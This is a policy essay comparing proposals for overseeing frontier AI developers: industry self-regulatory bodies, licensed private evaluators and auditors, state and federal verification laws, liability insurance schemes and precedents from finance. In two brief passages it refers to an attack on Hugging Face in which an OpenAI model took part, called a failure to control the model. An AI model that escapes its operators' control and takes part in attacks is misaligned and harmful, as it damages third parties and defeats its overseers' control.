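*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), published on 30 July, worked out many of the details that the companies and the Treasury had left open. Any company with a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP or more would have to join. Ten thousand modern chips running for 30 days provide about a tenth of that compute, and by Thomas's account only a handful of models on the market had reached the threshold. Thomas wants to replace it with a test of capabilities, because the size of a training run is an imprecise guide to what a model can do. Google likewise accepts 10²⁶ as a placeholder, but would let either NIST or the FARO write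 the replacement. Thomas would have the supervisor write it, because existing members would gain from setting the threshold where it suits them. That seems right, since a company whose model fell just below the threshold would also keep its failures out of the data.

Thomas changed the board's design between April and July. The first version gave each company a seat. In the second, member companies elect the industry governors together, which makes it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years. Each new governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this procedure would let the companies veto the people meant to watch them, including anyone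 who wanted to publish more of the companies' records.

An expanded CAISI, still in the Commerce Department but outside NIST, would supervise the self-regulatory body. Thomas expects that companies left alone would write just enough rules to satisfy the statute. CAISI could therefore request a rule on a named subject, such as a standard incident form, by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. The design combines two existing powers. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard but can't punish a poor response, while the SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises. The threat of an imposed rule works only if CAISI has enough staff to write a decent one, and on its current budget it probably doesn't.

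The body's enforcement staff would audit developers' work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Every model, including those used only internally, would have to pass a set of safety tests. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervisor. Each company would also appoint safety officers, who would form a joint committee that could report emerging risks directly to the board. Thomas proposes no incident database, so this committee is the closest the plan comes to near-miss reporting.

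A levy on the companies that supply computing power would pay for all of this, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. In April Thomas had wanted AI developers to pay fees directly. The levy would give any single developer less financial influence than direct fees would, and it would also cover foreign models running on American computers. Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate as a share of spending on computing. If that spending were $300 billion a year, a rate of 0.1 percent would raise $300 million, or 30 times CAISI's budget.

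Thomas says little about who could read the resulting records. The last column of this table mostly follows from who would do which job.

| Records | Why someone would collect them | Who could probably see them |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each large model | To decide which companies must join | The supervisor and the body's staff |
| Safety-test results | To decide whether a company may deploy a model | The body's staff; the board and supervisor in a dispute |
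| Audits of training and monitoring | To check that companies follow the rules | The same people, then a federal court on appeal |
| Safety officers' warnings | To alert the board to new risks | The board and safety officers at rival companies |
| Providers' sales of computing power | To calculate the levy | Whoever collects the levy |
| Register of approved open-weight models | To show which ones companies may deploy | At least the companies that host or deploy them |

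The insurer and the hospital would get almost nothing beyond the register. Sales figures wouldn't help the regulator find out who used 10²⁵ FLOP last month, since a total doesn't identify customers or their purposes. An industry governor hearing a dispute might read a competitor's test results, so the board would need strict rules about which governors hear which disputes.

### Five unresolved questions

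In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the specialists Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept FINRA as a reasonable starting point but think that proposals modeled on it have left the difficult decisions for later. They name five such decisions: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

They worry that industry money, and public governors whose own interests shift over time, could weaken the body's independence. FINRA's record partly supports this. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who said that fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label risky brokers "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms that handle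 securities disputes, so it isn't neutral. Still, FINRA could probably afford to be stricter, since it reports giving its members $150 million in rebates in 2025 (FINRA 2026).

An AI body would start with perhaps a dozen members, each with far more influence over it than a typical broker has over FINRA. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are also easier to watch than 3,000, among which a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide. Having fewer members makes misconduct easier to detect, but it doesn't make it easier to punish a company that supplies a large share of the experts.

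The comparison with finance is weakest on national security. FINRA inspections have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, while an AI body would soon learn which unreleased models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Allied governments may not accept a body funded by American companies as a legitimate judge of international standards. In the United States, people who worry about jobs and privacy may not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear.

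Each company currently decides whether to give evaluators access to its models, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Most of the people who could do the testing well work for the companies. FINRA's inspectors compare a broker's conduct with written rules, but AI evaluators have no settled science to apply. Tests become too easy as models improve, evaluators don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate is weak evidence about a model that the developer has since changed.

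Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three parts. Funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons, so anyone could compare results from different evaluators. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would coordinate the evaluations. Companies would commit both money and access, including access to unreleased models, in a single multi-year agreement so they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

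Neutral funding for the test specifications would deal with the worst conflict of interest, in which a company helps pay to define the test it has to pass. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the money would come from. If it came from government, officials could influence the specifications by threatening to cut it, which is the kind of political pressure that makes a private body attractive.

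The proposal for an industry self-regulatory body handles access to the data better than the other proposals do. The public would get unclassified ratings, the developer would get detailed findings in confidence, and officials with clearances would get the dangerous details. An insurer could use the ratings to decide which of two developers should pay more, but it would still need a failure rate to decide how much more.

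### The constitutional objection

US courts limit how far Congress can hand government power to private parties. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation may help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say. The more the organisation can coerce companies, the more supervision it needs. A body that can keep a company's model off the market therefore raises serious problems, while one that publishes optional tests raises few.

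In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, probably couldn't expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to Joseph Hoefer's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Hoefer supports an AI version of FINRA with real federal review that would expire after five years.

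Thomas answers the objection by giving the supervisor the power to approve every rule, hear appeals and enforce the rules itself. Some courts have indicated that a supervisor must also be able to edit rules, so Thomas would allow edits but limit their subjects, require reasons and let courts review disputes. These safeguards would probably satisfy the doctrine as courts now apply it, but they take time. In April Thomas wanted updates to tests to take effect immediately, as FINRA's minor changes do, but in July Thomas wrote that the doctrine prohibits rules from taking effect without government approval. Unless the law treats a new test as something less than a rule, the body would lose some of the speed that was a main reason to create it.

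An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this trade-off its main argument. In the early years of securities regulation, SEC chairman William O. Douglas described the government's role as a shotgun kept behind the door. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 because of gaps in the exchanges' self-regulation, and the SEC became much more involved in the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. Cato expects government involvement in an AI body to grow in the same way, until the body is effectively a federal regulator.

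Cato would instead charter several specialised private bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and a biological one to the health department, with CAISI setting minimum standards for all of them. Private experts would design and run tests, but compulsory disclosure and penalties would need a federal agency's decision or its prompt review. For incident data, a private body could write the reporting form and an agency could order companies to fill it in. That division looks sensible, and it could work with a single private body too. Having several creates a new problem when an incident falls under more than one subject. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was both a cyberattack and a failure to control a model, so two bodies might claim a similar case, or neither might.

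An industry body could face a constitutional challenge even if it had a supervisor. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause, which governs how people who exercise federal executive power get their jobs. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the courts agreed, the president would have to be able to remove the governors, and an AI body would lose the protection from politics that Thomas values most. FINRA is still operating, so the argument hasn't prevailed so far, but Congress would take a risk by relying on that protection.

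### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

With the government plan stalled, the largest developers began to build their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They had not publicly announced a launch by 5 December.

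SAFA would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors and support outside groups that test models before release, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The working group hasn't agreed whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members want it to because they think CAISI lacks the resources. If they prevail, SAFA would hold evaluation results, but there is no public plan for who could read them. Its incident guidelines could be useful even if it collected no data, because developers that followed them would all count the same kinds of events as incidents.

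Without a supervisor, SAFA couldn't legally require anyone to join or report. 李 reports that Meta and the many developers of open-weight models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, and the membership rules are still undecided. Nobody could impose a rule the founders didn't want, and a regulator would have no right to their records. The companies would also lack the legal protection that a statute could give rivals who agree on common standards. SAFA would lack statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, which Thomas named in April as the features that separate a self-regulatory body from voluntary self-regulation.

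Hoefer points out that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983, so a voluntary start has a precedent. But by then brokers that stayed out answered directly to the SEC, whereas AI developers that stay out of SAFA would have no comparable federal regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry also created an unsupervised body, which works alongside a government regulator that closely monitors the same plants. Both examples fit Steele's (2026) view, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, that self-regulation can be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

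Unlike a supervised body, SAFA wouldn't need a vote in Congress, and the White House couldn't stop it from publishing by ordering a supervisor to intervene. It would also avoid most of the constitutional problems because it wouldn't exercise government power. Some of the companies' representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later, and Thomas has described one that needs no new law. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, CAISI could approve the testing guidelines, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that followed them. Developers would have a commercial reason to join, but a company that sold nothing to the government could still keep its incident reports to itself.

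## The case for competing private providers

Neither an agency nor an industry body loses business when its tests go out of date. Supporters of private competition think firms will test better if they can lose customers, a licence or their own money for poor work. Under one of their two main plans, government decides what results it wants and licenses private evaluators that compete to deliver them. Under the other, insurers buy or produce the data, because they have to pay when it's wrong. The plans conflict over liability, because the best-known licensing proposal rewards developers with protection from it, while insurers only have a reason to care about AI failures if someone can sue over them.

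### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed the licensing plan in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that legislatures can't turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI, and that handing the job to industry standards groups lets private firms decide how much risk the public should bear.

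The proposal splits the job between government and private regulators. Government sets the required outcome, either as a number, such as how often a bank's AI may approve a fraudulent transaction, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one. Government audits the regulators and writes rules to keep them competing without being lenient with their customers.

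A private regulator for banks could build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI handled them. Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools and that competition between private regulators would attract the money to develop them. They also expect private regulators to work in many countries, with a licence from each, so governments could share a regulator without first agreeing on a treaty.

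Private regulators would collect a lot of data under this plan, but government would need data of its own to judge them. Officials could compare two regulators' incident rates only if both counted the same kinds of events and someone reported the number of tasks. A regulatory market therefore needs a common incident record before it can work properly, and competing regulators have little reason to build one for officials who might revoke their licences.

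Rare disasters make it even harder to judge regulators by their results. If a careless regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a careful regulator's have a 0.1 percent chance, the careless group still has a 95 percent chance of getting through five years without one. Officials would have to compare the regulators' methods instead, which takes the technical expertise that government is said to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances. These markets look best suited to frequent, measurable failures like fraud.

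### Ball's liability shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Ball proposed it while a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit behind the IVO idea. Government would authorise several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A developer that joined one and met its standard of care would be protected from tort liability (the duty to pay for harm done to others) when customers misused its models. Civil-rights and consumer-protection claims could still go ahead.

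Ball would have these bodies oversee whole companies. Developers change their models almost weekly, and some thresholds based on training compute missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. Overseeing the company would also cover models it uses only internally, which public benchmarks can't test.

Ball argues that developers need an intermediary to share safety information, because sharing it directly with each other risks breaking antitrust law. A private body that oversaw four developers could warn all four about an attack that had worked on one. But if the four had joined different bodies, each body would know only about its own client, and someone would still have to pass information between them.

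Whether developers would join depends on how much the protection is worth to them. A developer that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion judgment over misuse would gain an average of $10 million a year from the protection, so it would pay $5 million for certification. If it puts the chance at 0.1 percent, the protection is worth only $1 million and it would not join. One advantage is that the companies most worried about misuse have the most to gain from joining, whereas purely voluntary reporting mainly attracts companies with good records.

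Shielding certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse could leave victims without compensation. An injured person could still sue the customer, but the customer may have no money. The shield would also remove a source of data, since plaintiffs can demand internal documents. That data would be lost in exactly the cases where a certified developer's safeguards had failed.

### Private auditors with a public overseer

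*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the fullest plan for private evaluation. Private auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and would compare developers' practices with outside standards and the companies' own promises. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

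Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on government for the expertise, staff and speed that auditing requires. They also worry about concentrated power, and the administration's fight with Anthropic makes that worry easy to understand. A government auditor would have access to a company's model internals, staff and records of how it allocates computing power, and an administration could use that access against a company it disliked. Using several private auditors would spread the information among them, though each would also be another target for spies.

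The public part of the plan is an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Government would have the final say on its standards, and it could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. This keeps government out of the audits themselves, but it doesn't remove political control, because officials can refuse to approve strict standards.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, from which an insurer or hospital could tell how far the auditor had relied on the company's word. Level 1 is the best current practice. Level 2 requires more confidential information and looks at risks across the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers adopt it soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. A clean audit today therefore can't rule out that the company deceived the auditor about something important, because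 only a Level 4 audit could do that.

An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes. Brundage and colleagues propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when one stops being true. That would suit an insurer, whose policy may last a year. Full reports would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

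The contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which could all win work if audits became compulsory. They don't all endorse every claim, and their proposal calls for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors can depend on these companies for computing power as well as fees. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which an OpenAI model took part, used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. A small nonprofit would struggle to cover that cost for every serious incident.

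### California's retreat from immunity

California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's plan. The 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers and would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The bill then stalled, with no action recorded between 1 May 2025 and 5 January 2026 (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB813*).

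The bill came back in January with a new state commission that would designate IVOs, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A later version, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, included audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final law, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, does not include immunity, the commission or the advanced standard.

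A July 2026 article's description of SB 813 as having failed is now out of date. It was understandable at the time, because the attempt to grant immunity had failed and the bill hadn't yet cleared the legislature.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted law, which gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO) and the procedures for suspending one. Nobody has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding. The law doesn't require them to publish what they find about any model, so an insurer could learn how an IVO tests but would have to get the results from the developer.

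The companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more widely. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered AI audits from 1 January 2029. SB 813 defines these as audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The same agency will publish information about each auditor and let people report misconduct. The audit report goes to the audited company. The registry will help a hospital check who carried out an audit, but not whether the model passed.

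### Connecticut and Illinois

Connecticut will test competing verifiers in a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for the pilot. Participation is voluntary for developers. A verified developer may use its good standing as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not in state enforcement actions. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction.

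Hadfield and Clark want government to define the acceptable outcome, but in Connecticut each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurements and targets. The department then approves or rejects the application. This saves the department, a consumer-protection office, from deciding how safe a frontier model should be. It also means five independent verification organizations could verify models against five different standards, so a hospital couldn't assume that two verified models were equally safe.

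The IVOs must share data with the department and send it an annual report. They must also make developers participate "in a manner that is transparent to the public", but the act doesn't require them to publish full results. The department can revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the type of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the IVO's methods were materially deficient. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. By then it can tell whether developers will take part, but probably not whether verification prevents serious harm.

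Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but doesn't license auditors. Its law, signed in July 2026, covers developers that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). These developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor needs relevant expertise, but the state doesn't keep a list of approved firms.

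Lawyers describe the scope of these audits differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says they check compliance with the part of the act about published safety frameworks, while Levi and colleagues say they check compliance with the whole act. On either reading, the auditor mainly checks whether a company is following its rules, so a developer with an unambitious framework could pass.

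The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer decides what to remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It sends the same redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full report, so the regulator may learn no more than the hospital does. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold.

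### The FRONTIER Act

Only the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would combine compulsory evaluation with licensed evaluators. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. An earlier discussion draft would have had CAISI's director license the evaluators, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead gives that job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

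The bill sets two tiers for companies that train models above its compute threshold. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. It would need an independent audit each year of whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework is good enough. An insurer would learn much more from the assessment than from the audit, since a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

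The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If training becomes much cheaper, a company could build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion, and the under secretary would have no power to bring it into the scheme.

An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent evaluators could agree on a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and still reach opposite conclusions if one expects the model to speed up medical research and the other doesn't. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make that kind of choice. The under secretary would approve each IVO's methods in advance, but private evaluators would still make much of the choice.

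The licensing rules are better designed. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This would give evaluators a strong reason to put their warnings in writing. But they might also protect themselves by listing every conceivable flaw, which would make the serious ones hard to find.

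IVOs would submit their reports to the under secretary through a secure system, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The bill also provides for publications and redactions. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom's Andrew Freedman argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law. Both are reasons to have several evaluators, but neither shows that evaluators will compete on rigour. Scholl's objection, that developers will go to the quickest and cheapest evaluator, applies here too unless the under secretary notices poor work early.

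| Law or bill | Who approves the evaluators | Who must be evaluated | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs by criteria due in 2028 | Nobody | No requirement to publish results |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the same agency from 2029 | Nobody; it regulates the auditors | Information about auditors; the report goes to the audited company |
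| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs | Nobody | Participation must be transparent; data and yearly reports go to the department |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody, but auditors must be independent and competent | Large developers, yearly from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, not yet law | Under secretary of commerce licenses IVOs | Large developers audited; very large ones also assessed by IVOs | IVO reports go to the under secretary; the bill allows redactions |

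None of these creates a shared database of evaluation results. Even in Illinois, a reader would have to visit each developer's website and compare reports written by different auditors and redacted by different companies.

### Making insurers care

An insurer has good reason to pay for an honest evaluation, because it has to pay the claim if the evaluator misses a danger, while the evaluator may only lose a client. If the insurer puts the annual probability of a full claim on a $100 million policy at 1 percent and the true probability is 3 percent, it undercharges by $2 million a year. It can also ask for incident reports before it sells cover, and charge more to a developer that refuses.

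Few insurers are in that position today, because regulators have let many of them exclude AI damage from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on pending requests for exclusions. They also want governments to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who contributed to that proposal, would go much further. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that ordinary lawsuits can't deter the worst disasters. A developer that caused a trillion dollars of damage would go bankrupt long before paying for it all, and a big enough catastrophe might leave no courts. When a smaller accident could have been far worse, he therefore wants courts to add punitive damages for the risk the developer took.

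The awards can be very large. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the expected damage from the worst case was $1 billion, so the developer might owe 100 times the actual loss. Weil would also apply strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. Finally, legislatures would require developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous models. Before deploying a model, developers would have to convince an insurer that it was safe enough to cover.

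Compulsory insurance would make data on near misses valuable to insurers, since each near miss could be an early sign of a huge award. But the size of the award depends on a probability that nobody can measure. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would make the award a hundred times smaller. Some states, including California and New York, also don't let insurers pay punitive damages. Unless those states changed that rule, developers would bear the cost that was meant to make insurers track near misses.

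Ball and Weil disagree about liability as well as about whether private bodies should be compulsory. Ball would remove liability for users' misuse to attract developers to private oversight. Weil's proposal depends on developers being liable, because otherwise insurers would have nothing to insure. A law could combine the two by capping the damages certified developers owe instead of giving them full immunity, but insurers would then have no financial stake in harm above the cap.

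### Underwriters Laboratories

The usual precedent for insurers producing safety data is Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. The 1893 Chicago World's Fair filled temporary buildings with electric lights, and fire insurers worried about the wiring. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who came to inspect it, persuaded insurers to pay for a small testing laboratory, which opened in 1894. UL tested products, published lists of those that passed and later let manufacturers put its label on them. Insurers and city inspectors could then rely on UL's tests instead of running their own.

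Funding Underwriters Laboratories (UL) was cheap for insurers, because a single laboratory's results could prevent fires in thousands of insured buildings. It also suited the public, since anyone could look for the label. But within about 25 years, fees from manufacturers were covering UL's costs instead. Critics of AI auditing now worry about a similar arrangement, in which developers pay for audits of their own systems. Since 1988 the federal workplace-safety agency has recognised competing laboratories, so UL now works in something like a licensed market. Its commercial arm, UL Solutions, sold shares to the public in 2024.

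UL is good evidence that insurers will pay to start a testing organisation when losses are frequent and they can't easily judge the risk themselves. AI fits the second condition better than the first. Electrical fires were common enough for insurers to see which faults caused them, while serious AI losses are still few. A developer can also change a model the week after it passes a test, whereas a lamp stays the same.

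### Trout's conditions

Insurance doesn't automatically make companies safer. A fully insured company may take more risks because somebody else will pay for the losses, and an insurer can raise its prices instead of inspecting the company. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, examines when insurers do reduce risk, with nuclear power as the main precedent.

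Trout recommends that developers alone be liable for catastrophic AI events, and for events that could easily have become catastrophes, whether or not anyone was careless. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance up to the cap. Each condition affects insurers' interest in data. If others, such as a hospital or cloud provider, might share the liability, the developer's insurer has less reason to investigate. The cap makes the risk small enough for insurers to accept. Compulsory insurance prevents reckless developers from operating uninsured and keeps them in insurers' records.

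Trout expects insurers to respond by modelling the causes of accidents, monitoring developers, advising them on prevention and even lobbying for stricter regulation. Because disasters are rare, insurers would have to study near misses and evaluation results in detail, much as a safety agency would, rather than wait for claims to accumulate.

The nuclear precedent supports this only partly, since it isn't a competitive market. American plants must carry $500 million of liability cover, which a single pool of insurers provides, and the pool sends its own inspectors. Trout gives the winner's curse as a reason to avoid ordinary competition. If a developer's true expected loss is $10 million a year, and three insurers estimate it at $7 million, $10 million and $13 million, the developer buys from the first, which has underestimated the risk. Better shared data would bring the estimates closer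 together. A pool solves the problem more completely, but it is close to a monopoly.

Insurers also have little financial reason to prevent damage beyond the amount they have promised to pay. With a $500 million limit, a $50 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million one. If the disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, society expects to lose $50 million a year and the insurer only $500,000. An evaluation that cost $5 million and would reliably prevent the disaster would be a bargain for society, but the insurer wouldn't buy it. Nuclear law raises the amount available by making all reactor operators contribute after a very large accident, up to roughly $16 billion in total. That gives operators a reason to watch each other, but $16 billion is still far less than the damage from the AI catastrophes that Weil worries about.

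*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a public insurer for the worst risks. Developers would have to pay the government a fee based on the risk they create. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including developers' own staff, and would pay them in a way designed to reward honest answers. This would put a government body back in charge of insuring the worst risks, and it would need its own access to evaluation results and incident reports to check the experts' answers.

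### The terrorism-risk data call

Even an insurer with excellent data has a reason to keep it private. If it discovers that one developer's agents fail twice as often as another's, it can charge each developer the right price while its competitors have to guess. Publishing the finding would give that advantage away. Insurers do sometimes pool their loss data, partly because American antitrust law gives them more freedom to do so than it gives most industries. The government can also require them to share it, as it does for terrorism insurance.

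After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. In 2002, Congress created a programme that requires commercial insurers to offer the cover and has the government share very large losses. A 2015 law ordered the Treasury to collect data from the insurers each year on premiums earned, prices, the location of insured property, how many customers buy the cover and how much of the risk insurers pass to reinsurers, the companies that insure them.

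To protect confidentiality, Congress told the Treasury to hire a statistical aggregator wherever possible. The aggregator combines many insurers' records and gives the Treasury figures that don't identify any one insurer. The Treasury uses these figures in its public reports to Congress, so outsiders can see how the whole market is working without seeing an individual insurer's book of business.

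Insurers and regulators could use an AI version of the Treasury's terrorism insurance data collection to see how much cover developers have, what it costs and which industries can't get it. If the collection included claims, and someone also counted the tasks AI systems perform, insurers could begin to estimate the failure rates they lack. This would not require a new public agency, because the Treasury already runs the terrorism collection.

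The comparison with terrorism insurance fails in several ways. Government has leverage over terrorism insurers because it shares their largest losses, but it gives AI insurers no similar protection. The terrorism data describe policies, not how attacks happened, while an AI regulator needs to know which model failed and why. Anonymity would also be harder to protect, because thousands of businesses buy terrorism cover but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Anyone in the industry could probably guess which one had bought a $2 billion policy. An aggregator could hide the developer's identity by publishing only industry totals, but these would be of little use to an insurer setting that developer's premium.

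## One collector or several

Even if every developer used the same incident form, someone would have to decide whether to collect the forms in one organisation or several. Supporters of a single collector point out that a developer would file each report only once and one team could look for patterns across all of them. If three hospitals report the same fault in a diagnostic model to three different collectors, each collector sees a single failure, so none of them knows to warn other hospitals.

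People who favor several collectors worry that a single one could run out of money, misclassify a serious failure or grow too close to the companies that report to it, and that nobody else would have the records to notice. They accept that society will pay for some of the work twice. Lenders, derivatives traders and software-security teams have all faced this choice and have lived with the results long enough to learn from them.

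### Credit registries and credit bureaus

A bank considering a loan wants to know whether the applicant has defaulted elsewhere. In some countries the central bank runs a public credit registry, and lenders must report to it. In others a private credit bureau gathers similar information from lenders, which supply it in return for access to everyone else's. In *Private credit in 129 countries*, Djankov, McLiesh and Shleifer (2007) counted 133 countries in 2003, of which 71 had a public registry and 55 had a private bureau. About 80 percent had at least one, so roughly 20 had both and 27 had neither.

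They then compared lending to private borrowers, as a share of GDP, across 129 of these countries. Their regression controlled for the size and growth of the economy, inflation, creditors' legal rights and the time courts take to enforce a debt. The table gives the difference in lending associated with each institution, in percentage points of GDP. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

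| | All countries | Poorer half | Richer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bureau | +20.8* | +14.2* | +7.4 |
| Public registry | +7.2 | +9.9* | −0.1 |

In the poorer half of countries, both private bureaus and public registries are associated with more lending. In the richer half, neither clearly is, and creditors' legal rights matter more. Countries with a bureau or registry may differ from others in ways the regression didn't control for, so Djankov and colleagues also compared lending before and after countries introduced one. Private credit was about 8 percentage points higher in the five years after a private bureau opened than in the five years before, and about 7 points higher for a public registry. The samples were small, at 29 and 36 countries, and over three years the rises weren't statistically significant. Governments may also open a registry because they expect lending to grow.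 This is decent evidence that sharing credit information increases lending, but it doesn't show that either form works better.

An earlier survey of 49 countries points the same way. In *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, Jappelli and Pagano (2000) found that bank lending was more than 20 percentage points of GDP higher where lenders shared information. They found no difference between public and private sharing, and took this as a sign that one can substitute for the other. A regression on 40 countries could easily miss a real difference, so their other test is more convincing. A private bureau already existed in only 30 percent of the countries with a public registry, against 65 percent of those without one. Governments seem to have built registries mainly where no private bureau had formed.

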